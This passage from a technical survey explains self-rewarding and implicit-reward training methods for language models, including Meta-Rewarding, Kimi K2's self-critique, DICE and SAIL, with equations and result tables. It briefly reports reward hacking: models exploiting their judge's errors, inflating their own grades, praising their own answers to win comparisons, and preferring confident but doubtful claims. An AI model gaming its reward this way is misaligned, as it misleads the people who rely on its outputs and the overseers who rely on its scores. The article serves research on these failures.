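| AlpacaEval 2.0, % wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
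| Judge's agreement with human rankings, % of pairs | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Mean answer length, characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, conversation score out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics, % correct | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions, factual recall, % correct | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science, % correct | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| MMLU, broad knowledge, % correct | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

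M3's win rate on AlpacaEval was 20.44%, higher than the 13.87% for Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. But these win rates aren't corrected for length, as later AlpacaEval results are, and M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. The gains also varied by subject, with win rates barely changing on mathematics and logical reasoning. The team therefore concludes that the training mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had.

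Most of the judge's improvement came before self-rewarding began. Training on 1,630 seed examples, filtered using human rankings, raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added three points. Those rounds included no examples of judging, so the team suggests that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. That's plausible, but with only 541 test examples, part of the three-point rise could be due to chance. The share of answers with full marks from the judge that people also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

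### Outside help in the loop

Training also involved other models. Llama 2-Chat, itself trained with human feedback, wrote the prompts, but this help may not have been essential, since an appendix reports that the model in training can write them too. Claude 2's role in choosing the checkpoint is harder to dismiss, because a model can go wrong by training on its own labels for too long, and here a stronger model from another company guarded against that. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers on 253 prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and the team used the results to decide when to stop.

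GPT-4 did most of the final evaluation. It shares at least some biases with other language models, including one toward longer answers, so its judgments are weaker evidence than people's. In the human evaluation, which used 50 prompts, three of the authors judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Their majority verdicts also showed a growing advantage over the fine-tuned baseline. Blinding prevents simple favouritism, but the annotators could still see when one answer was twice as long as the other.

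The model produced the labels, but the prompts, the stopping point and most of the evidence of success came from other sources. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one model in one setting, did no safety evaluation, and left open whether reward hacking would appear in longer runs.

### Grading the grades

In that scheme, only the seed examples directly train the model to judge. If its judging stalls while its answers improve, the grades stop separating good answers from better ones, and further training may only teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third task for the same model. Besides writing answers as the actor and grading them as the judge, it acts as a meta-judge, comparing two of the judge's evaluations of one answer and picking the more accurate.

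The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on the earlier study's seed judging data. In each of four rounds, the actor wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the judge graded every answer 11 times with the same five-point rubric.

The actor's preference pairs come from the average grades, with an adjustment for length. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. All answers with a score $s$ that satisfies

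$$s \;\ge\; (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the winner. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how wide this top band is. The loser is the longest answer in a matching band at the bottom. With the leap-year scores and $\rho = 0.32$, the top band starts at 3.83 and includes A, C and D. If A is the shortest, the pair becomes A over B, and the invented anecdote no longer gets a reward. The rule doesn't detect the error, of course. It removes an incentive to add material, whether true or false.

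To train the judge, the method takes the answer whose grades vary most. In the example this is C, which the model graded 5 when it valued the fact about 1900 and 3 when it considered the fact extraneous. The meta-judge reads the question, the answer, the rubric and two evaluations, and compares the evaluations in both orders. If it favours one position, wins from that position count for less. For example, if the first-listed evaluation wins 60% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the results into a rating for each evaluation, similar to an Elo rating in chess, and the highest- and lowest-rated evaluations form a preference pair. DPO trains the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of evaluations together.

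All this takes much more computing than the original method, which needed 12 judge calls per prompt. Grading seven answers 11 times each takes 77 calls, and comparing 11 evaluations two at a time in both orders takes another 110.

The table compares Meta-Rewarding with ordinary self-rewarding under a similar length rule. The AlpacaEval win rates include the length correction. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, with GPT-4 again judging the answers. Both runs began from the fine-tuned model in the first column.

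| Measure | Fine-tuned | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
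| Agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score rose from 22.9% before any fine-tuning to 39.4%, and ordinary self-rewarding produced most of the gain. The model's answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout. This resolves the main doubt about the Llama 2 results by showing that self-rewarding can raise GPT-4's ratings without making answers longer.

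The case for the meta-judge is weaker. Its advantage on AlpacaEval was less than a point after three rounds and four points after the last one. On Arena-Hard the final gap was 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2 on each score. The judge also didn't clearly improve. Its agreement with human rankings peaked in round two and finished slightly below where it started. Wu, Yuan and colleagues think this is because the human-written answers in the test differed more and more from the answers the judge saw in training. On the original Llama model's answers, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 on 64.5% of the pairs it had picked out as best and worst. Ordinary self-rewarding, which gave the judge no direct training after the seed data, reached 64.4%.

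The meta-judge also quickly became more biased. It preferred the evaluation with the higher grade 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round, so it would choose the 5 over the 3 for answer C almost regardless of the reasons given. That taught the judge to give higher grades, and within two rounds its average grade for the same model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every answer scores close to 5, it is hard to tell from the grades which one is better. The meta-judge's bias towards the first-listed evaluation grew as well. The team trained the judge in only the first two rounds, trained the actor alone in the last two, and chose $\rho$ and the checkpoint separately for each round.

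### Training one model to answer and judge

A meta-judge has the same trust problem as the judge it evaluates, because the same model still supplies every label. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests classifying self-trained judges by the evidence that continues to anchor them. Most designs from 2025 and 2026 have such an anchor and differ mainly in what evidence they use.

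Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, a paper at the AAAI conference, train one model as both "player" and "referee". Their training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. Each training batch mixes three kinds of data. On mathematics and coding problems, the reward comes from checking the answer. On preference data, the model scores a set of answers that already have a ranking from people or other AI models, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$:

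$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the score the model gives answer $i$, and $g_i$ is its place in the known ranking, with higher numbers for better answers. For example, if the known order from best to worst is A, C, B and the model gives A 7 points, C 8 and B 2, it misorders A and C but orders the other two pairs correctly. The reward is therefore (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

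Only the third kind of data, open-ended prompts, involves self-rewarding. The model writes eight answers, scores all eight in a single pass, and uses the scores as rewards. Training leaves out these prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model can first learn to judge from known answers.

The combined training raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to 44.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2% for a policy trained with a separate reward model of the same type. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the scores were 16.5% and 12.1% respectively. The advantage was smaller on Qwen3-8B, at 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and none on average in mathematics. Llama 3.1-8B collapsed in training, and the team had to switch to a version with extra training in reasoning.

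Lu and colleagues also varied the mixture of data, which shows more about self-rewarding than the headline comparison does. RewardBench tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers:

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 41.6 |
| Preference data only, as a separate reward model | 83.6 | n/a |
| Reasoning and open-ended prompts | 62.4 | n/a |
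| Preference data and open-ended prompts | 84.7 | 43.1 |
| Preference data and reasoning | 85.2 | 31.4 |
| All three in equal parts | n/a | 44.8 |

Without preference data, the referee hardly improved on the base model, and the team concludes that a base model can't learn to judge reliably from its own rewards alone. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 without this training, so the conclusion may not apply to models already trained to follow instructions.

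The paper's claim that the unified model judges better than a dedicated reward model relies on a score of 85.2. That score comes from a run without open-ended prompts, in which the model never trained on its own scores. It is good evidence that practice at reasoning improves judging, but not that self-rewarding does. The open-ended prompts made a large difference to the model's answers, which scored 44.8% on AlpacaEval with them and 31.4% without. Much of that difference is ability the base model already had, since it scored 41.6% and training on only the other two kinds of data lowered its score by 10 points.

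Training a model to critique can also fail to make it a usable judge. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to critique code as well as write it, and its coding improved. The researchers then had it write 10 solutions to each test problem and critique every solution 64 times, but using these critiques brought no gain. They argue that critique training helps the model catch mistakes while it is still reasoning, but not when it is judging a finished solution with the reasoning removed. This is a warning for self-rewarding, which depends on ranking finished answers, though mainly on technical tasks, since poor code may be harder to spot by reading than a poor reply in conversation.

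Another way to anchor a judge is to build pairs whose better answer is known in advance. According to the survey, a 2024 method called Self-Taught Evaluators constructs a good answer and a worse one for each human-written instruction, then trains the judge on those of its own explanations that reach the right verdict. *J-Zero* (2026) trains its judge continually alongside the policy but uses no labels that depend on the judge's own output, because they could reinforce its biases. It combines two kinds of pair, since one kind alone could leave the judge unable to recognise answers better than the current policy's.

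In *JarvisEvo* (2025), a photo-editing system, the model rewards itself for its edits, and in a second loop it learns to match people's scores for image quality and for following instructions. When the model trains on editing, the updates exclude the text of its own scores. Otherwise, it could presumably learn to raise its reward by writing higher scores.

Some methods train only part of the judge. In *EvoLM* (2026), a rubric generator writes criteria for each question, and a frozen judge scores the answers against them. The generator is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses one Qwen3-8B model to write both the answers and the criteria, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B to score the answers. A frozen scorer can't learn to inflate its grades as the Meta-Rewarding judge did, and people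 can read the criteria. But a criterion such as "makes no false historical claims" helps only if the scorer can identify the Caesar anecdote as false.

### Judges trained on their own consistency

Some recent work tries to improve the judge rather than the policy, with less human labelling. *ConsistRM*, by Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Baidu, uses agreement among a judge's verdicts as the training label.

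 For each pair of answers, the judge writes eight evaluations, each ending in a verdict. The label combines these votes with the labels the same pair received earlier in training:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j \;+\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} e\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is −1 if evaluation $j$ favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second, $K$ is 8, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the list of earlier labels. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the total. Suppose five evaluations now favour the first answer and three the second, for an average of −0.25, while both earlier labels favoured the second answer, for an average of +1. The total is +0.75, so the label favours the second answer. The three minority evaluations get a reward of +1, and the five majority evaluations get −1. Including earlier labels keeps the labels stable but makes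 early mistakes slow to correct. The first time all eight evaluations contradict a unanimous history, the total is only zero.

A smaller reward of 0.1 goes to evaluations that reach the labelled verdict and whose written reasoning most resembles that of the others. A separate model measures the resemblance.

ConsistRM raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over five judging benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels reached 72.5%, and a simple majority vote without the history reached 71.7%. The human-labelled run lacked the reward for similar reasoning, though, and without that reward ConsistRM scored 72.2%. This suggests that the self-generated labels were about as useful as human labels here, and that the extra reward added about a point.

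The method also relies on some human labels. Liang and colleagues took their training pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, and used its labels to remove every pair that the model already judged correctly eight times out of eight. This left 12,098 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. They therefore used human labels to choose the questions, but not the training answers. A developer without labels would not know which pairs to keep. The accuracy of the self-generated labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training.

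Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Baidu, return to judging judgements in *ReflectRM*, but use human labels to decide which judgement is right. The judge evaluates a HelpSteer3 pair several times. They then pair an evaluation that reached the human verdict with one that did not, and train the model to tell which reasoning is better. The best mixture had one such pair for every four ordinary ones. It scored 80.3% on two benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for the same amount of data made up only of ordinary pairs.

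To judge a new pair of answers, the trained model writes eight evaluations and picks the one with the highest confidence, measured by the probabilities of its least likely words. It then compares the other seven with that one and takes a majority vote among those it rates above it. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 72.7% to 76.4%, while ordinary training on human labels reached 73.5%. Consistency improved more, with the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rising from 54.3% to 64.5%, averaged over five benchmarks. The method takes about twice as much computing as a plain vote among eight evaluations.

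The meta-judge in *ReflectRM* has an outside standard of correctness, while the one in Meta-Rewarding relied only on its own judgments, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. However, the main experiments in both Baidu papers test judges on fixed benchmarks, so they don't show how much a policy would gain from training on the improved labels or whether the judge would stay accurate as the policy changed.

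### Self-critique in Kimi K2

At least one widely used model, Kimi K2, has been trained on its own judgements. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the trillion-parameter model in July 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks whose results no program can check, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Kimi's launch post gives writing a research report as another example of such a task.

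K2 first learned to judge answers during supervised fine-tuning, from a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. In reinforcement learning, it generated several answers to each open-ended prompt, then acted as the critic and compared them in pairs against rubrics. Core rubrics covered clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. To counter reward hacking, two prescriptive rules barred answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they were good. Without the second rule, the policy could learn to win comparisons by including praise of its own answers.

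Moonshot kept updating the critic throughout training, using K2's answers to training tasks with checkable results, so that the critic's standards would keep up with the policy. This assumes that skill at judging mathematics or code carries over to judging prose. Lu and colleagues' finding that reasoning practice improves a model's judging gives that some support, but the K2 report includes no comparison that isolates the effect.

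It also does not isolate what self-critique contributed to the finished model. On July 17, 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind votes by people. Those votes are better evidence than another model's approval, but they reflect everything that went into K2, including its pretraining and its training on checkable tasks.

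Moonshot reports that the critic may favour confident answers even where the facts are uncertain, because the rubrics reward a single clear answer and penalise disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate". A K2-style critic might therefore prefer an answer that states the Caesar anecdote as fact over one that admits it is doubtful.

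## Preference labels computed from the model's own probabilities

A model trained with DPO can label its answers without generating any text, whereas a judge must write at least a grade for each one. This is possible because DPO training makes the model's probabilities reflect people's preferences. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model. DICE and SAIL, the two main methods in this family, use this score to label new answers.

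### Deriving the implicit reward

The implicit reward follows from the standard RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, Rafailov and colleagues use a solution that was already known from earlier work on reinforcement learning:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

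The policy $\pi_r$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, substitute $\pi_r$ into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

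Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So every policy is the ideal policy for some reward, and its probabilities determine that reward except for the last term. No one can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum covers every text the model could write. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels.

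For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal policy gives them probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%. The logs of the ratios of these probabilities to the reference probabilities are 0.38 and −0.62. Each is lower than the true reward by 1.12, which is $\log Z(x)$, so the difference between them is still 1.0, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

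Dropping the last term leaves the implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can reproduce the preferences of any reward function. But the missing term differs between prompts, so an implicit reward of 0.2 on one prompt and 0.1 on another does not mean the first answer is better.

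Here is an example with $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | −36 | −35 | −1 | −0.1 |

The rewards differ by 0.3, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 0.574. A gets the higher reward even though the policy is about 55 times as likely to write B, because preference training made A about 7.4 times as probable as before and cut B's probability to about 37% of its former value. If the reward were raw log-probability, B would score higher.

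This scoring needs no judge calls. The policy and the reference model each process the finished answer once, and a network can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, whereas it has to write a judgement one token at a time. The developer must still keep the reference model available. The score reflects only the changes made by preference training, so before any DPO, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every answer scores zero.

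### DICE

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, turned this score into a training loop called DICE. It starts from a model that has already been through DPO, and each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores every answer.
3. A length penalty adjusts the scores, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.
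4. The new pairs are mixed with some of the preference data from the original DPO training.
5. DPO trains the policy on the mixture, with the policy from the start of the round as the new reference model.

The reference model therefore changes each round. In the first round, the implicit reward compares the DPO-trained model with the model before DPO, so it reflects everything the model learned from the original preference data. In the second, it compares the policy after round one with the policy before it, so it reflects only what the first round changed. The original labels affect this second reward only through the labels the model made in round one and the old data mixed in.

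The length penalty subtracts a constant $\alpha$ for every character:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length. Without the penalty, winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the value of $\alpha$ that brought this average difference closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$ it was −21 characters. The search needs no training runs, because it only re-ranks answers that already have scores.

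The experiments used two models, Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO on the public dataset UltraFeedback. The team describes this data as human preferences, but GPT-4 produced the labels. Each round trained on 9,600 pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. In the judge runs, the model graded its own answers with the five-point rubric from the original self-rewarding study, without special training in judging.

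| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on old data | 13.4 | 5.0 | n/a | 20.2 | 21.0 | n/a |
| Model as judge | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |

Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's AlpacaEval score by 8.0 points from 12.7%, and Llama's by 9.4 points from 18.2%. On Arena-Hard, with a large Mistral model as the judge, Zephyr rose from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama from 22.3% to 39.1%. A third round removed most of the AlpacaEval gains. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall.

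DICE clearly beat the untrained judge, perhaps because the judge's whole-number grades from 0 to 5 can't separate several good answers, while the implicit reward almost never produces a tie. A judge trained on seed examples might have done better.

Most of the gain depended on the length penalty. The next table gives Zephyr's results after one round, with no old data mixed in.

| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length, characters |
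|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| $\alpha = 0.046$ | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |

Without a length penalty, DICE improved on the starting model's 12.7% by less than a point. Putting the penalty in the DPO loss, as an earlier method does, reached 16.3% at best. Even with the length correction, the Llama model's answers probably grew longer, since its raw win rate went from 2.7 points below the length-controlled rate to 3.4 points above it after two rounds.

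Old data mattered less, and the best amount depended on the model. Zephyr scored highest with half old data, at 20.7%. It scored 18.9% with none and 17.9% with a quarter, so some of this variation may be noise. Llama did best with a tenth, but scored only 0.6 points higher than with none. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model requires less old data because its own pairs are good enough. They chose these proportions using AlpacaEval itself, which could inflate the scores, although using Arena-Hard would have led to the same choices.

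Labels derived from the old data contain no new information about what people want, but they can still teach the model something new by applying the existing information to the answers the policy now gives. This helps partly because DPO on a fixed dataset can lower its loss without making a bad answer less likely if that answer is missing from the dataset. If the policy often gives such an answer, sampling will probably find it, and the implicit reward may then rank it last.

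The new pairs also helped three alternatives to DPO, though by less. A run that instead used the implicit reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached only 13.3%. The team tuned that run very little, so PPO may be able to do better.

### Whether the reward holds for new answers

DICE assumes that the implicit reward has learned people's preferences and that it still ranks answers correctly when the policy writes new ones. Chen and colleagues tested the second assumption on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, using GPT-4o's choices as the standard. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choices on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons.

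However, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit rewards generalize less well than explicit reward models, which add a small scoring layer to the language model. The two fitted their training data about equally well, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The researchers conclude that repeated rounds of DPO should use an explicit reward model.

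Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a more controlled experiment in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a "golden" reward model to stand in for people and had it label a public dataset. They then trained an explicit preference model and a DPO policy from the same starting model and the same labels. The explicit model judged newly generated answers more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did. Three rounds of DPO with labels from the explicit model also beat offline DPO, although both approaches started with the same golden labels.

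The researchers argue that this extra accuracy explains part of the advantage of iterative training, along with the use of the policy's own answers. To get this accuracy faster, they trained a policy on the old answers, with the explicit model's predicted probabilities as labels. The policy performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train. If the researchers are right, DICE loses part of the benefit of fresh labels.

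The disagreement with Chen and colleagues' test may arise because the two tests checked labels against different judges. The golden reward model is an explicit reward model, so its judgements could agree more with those of other explicit reward models. GPT-4o's judgements may resemble those of GPT-4, whose labels Zephyr was trained on, but that would also help the separate reward models trained on those labels. The models also differed in size, from 1.4 billion parameters for the smallest policy in the golden-reward experiment to 7 billion for Zephyr. Neither test used human judgements of the new answers, so it is unclear which kind of reward would label them better.

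*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the gap. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and two sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward instead sums the log-probabilities of the answer's particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward of "A year is about 365 and a quarter days long" may therefore leave the reward of "Each orbit takes roughly six hours more than 365 days" unchanged, and can even lower it.

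They tested this by training both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit rewards were usually more accurate on ordinary test answers and on versions paraphrased or translated into another language. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differed in subject from the training data.

The same researchers also rule out the explanation that an implicit reward is weak because the model must learn to write good answers to recognise them. They trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model could not produce any correct routes, but its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward.

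These results suggest that DICE is safest when new answers are worded much like those in the original comparisons. A policy's own answers are probably similar at first, because DPO trained it on those comparisons, but they probably become less similar over several rounds. CREAM, which also uses the implicit reward, is designed to limit this drift.

### Online RLHF as a two-level problem

DICE alternates between labelling and training, and treats each batch of answers as fixed while it trains on them. Ding and colleagues object that this ignores a circular dependence. The reward determines which policy is best, and that policy determines which answers people compare in order to learn the reward. Their method, SAIL, builds this circle into the objective, which has two levels:

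$$\min_{r}\; -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_r,\; \text{labels} \sim p^*}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The upper level optimizes the reward to best predict the oracle's preferences $p^*$. The lower level optimizes the policy for that reward, and the optimal policy generates the answer pairs used in the upper level. Solving this problem directly requires computing how a small change in the reward affects the outcome of an entire training run. That computation involves second derivatives and the inverse of an enormous matrix, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

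The identity behind DPO removes the lower level. Since every policy is ideal for its own implicit reward, Ding and colleagues can replace $r$ with that reward and search over policies directly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta,\; \text{labels} \sim p^*}\big[F_\theta\big], \qquad F_\theta = \log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

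where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. This is the DPO objective, except that the answers come from the policy in training. The difference matters when calculating the gradient, the direction in which to change $\theta$. Changing the parameters changes both how the policy scores a pair and how often the pair appears, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta \,\nabla\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

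The first part is the ordinary DPO update. The second part changes which answers the policy generates. Because $F_\theta$ is the logarithm of a probability, it is negative, so the second part makes both answers in a pair less likely. This effect is stronger when the policy predicts the label less well. If A wins in the worked example, $F_\theta$ is −0.55. If A's lead were 3 instead of 0.3, $F_\theta$ would be −0.05.

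Over many pairs, this moves the policy towards answers that are easy to tell apart. Ding and colleagues see this as efficient exploration because such pairs are diverse. But the policy can also improve its score by producing fewer pairs that it cannot easily rank. This is nearly the opposite of active learning, where the hard comparisons are often the ones worth labelling.

### Replacing the oracle

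So far SAIL still needs an oracle to label the new answers. To do without one, Ding and colleagues start from an offline dataset of labelled pairs and replace $p^*$ with a mixture:

$$q_\theta = \lambda\, p_\theta + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\mathrm{off}}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the preference probability from the policy's implicit reward, $p_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the estimate from the offline data, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the offline label is that A beats B, the policy's own probability of this is 0.574, and $\lambda = 0.3$, the mixture gives A an 87% chance of winning.

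If the policy alone chose this label, by drawing a winner at random with its own probabilities, the ordinary DPO update would be zero on average. A wins 57.4% of the time, and the update then widens A's lead by an amount proportional to 0.426. B wins 42.6% of the time, and the update then narrows A's lead by an amount proportional to 0.574. Weighted by how often they occur, these changes cancel exactly.

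This leaves a third gradient term, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[F_\theta \nabla F_\theta]$, which appears because the labels now depend on the policy too. In the example, it gives a small net push towards A, the answer the policy already favours. In general, it makes the policy more confident in its existing preferences, whether or not they are right. DICE has much the same effect more directly, since it always labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

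SAIL comes in three variants, and only the first two are self-rewarding. Ding and colleagues first tested them on Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small model, with 10,000 examples from a helpfulness and safety dataset. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The gains are in percentage points over ordinary DPO.

| Variant | Source of added answers | Source of added labels | Gain in win rate | Extra training time |
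|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Offline dataset | Policy | 3.9 | 12% |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | 11.6 | 86% |
| DPR | Policy | Separate reward model | 11.4 | 189% |

DDP needs little compute because it generates no text. It also learned to separate the dataset's answers by much wider margins than the other variants did, which the team interprets as overfitting to answers of that kind. DPP has to generate answers, and DPR also has to run a large reward model on them. DPP matched DPR's win rate, which is the best evidence here for self-made labels because both variants train on the policy's answers and differ mainly in the source of the labels.

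The results for larger models, trained on UltraFeedback, are less uniform:

| Training | Phi-3 (3.8B), % wins | Llama-3 (8B), % wins | Phi-3, MT-Bench | Llama-3, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 31.3 | 34.0 | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2 | 39.1 | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9 | 36.4 | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7 | 50.4 | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3 | 47.2 | 8.37 | 8.61 |

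DPP beat ordinary DPO on every measure in the table, by 11 to 13 points on win rate. DDP had a lower win rate than DPO on Llama, so relabelling old answers seems to bring little reliable benefit.

Ding and colleagues kept the share of newly generated examples at or below 30%, so the policy supplied only a minority of the training signal. They did this partly to limit training time, and they found that DPP could become unstable above that level. They compared SAIL mainly with offline DPO, leaving out iterative DPO and PPO as main baselines because of the compute they require. The experiments therefore don't show whether SAIL's extra gradient terms do better than a simple loop like DICE.

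### Using the strength of a preference

DICE reduces every comparison to a winner and a loser, even when the scores are almost equal. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the strength of the preference. A copy of the starting model judges two answers, and its next-token probabilities for "A" and "B" serve as the label instead of the implicit reward. If these are 0.7 and 0.3, training moves the policy's implicit preference towards 0.7 and stops there, whereas DPO would keep pushing it towards 1. The method still needs judge calls, but the judge doesn't write an evaluation.

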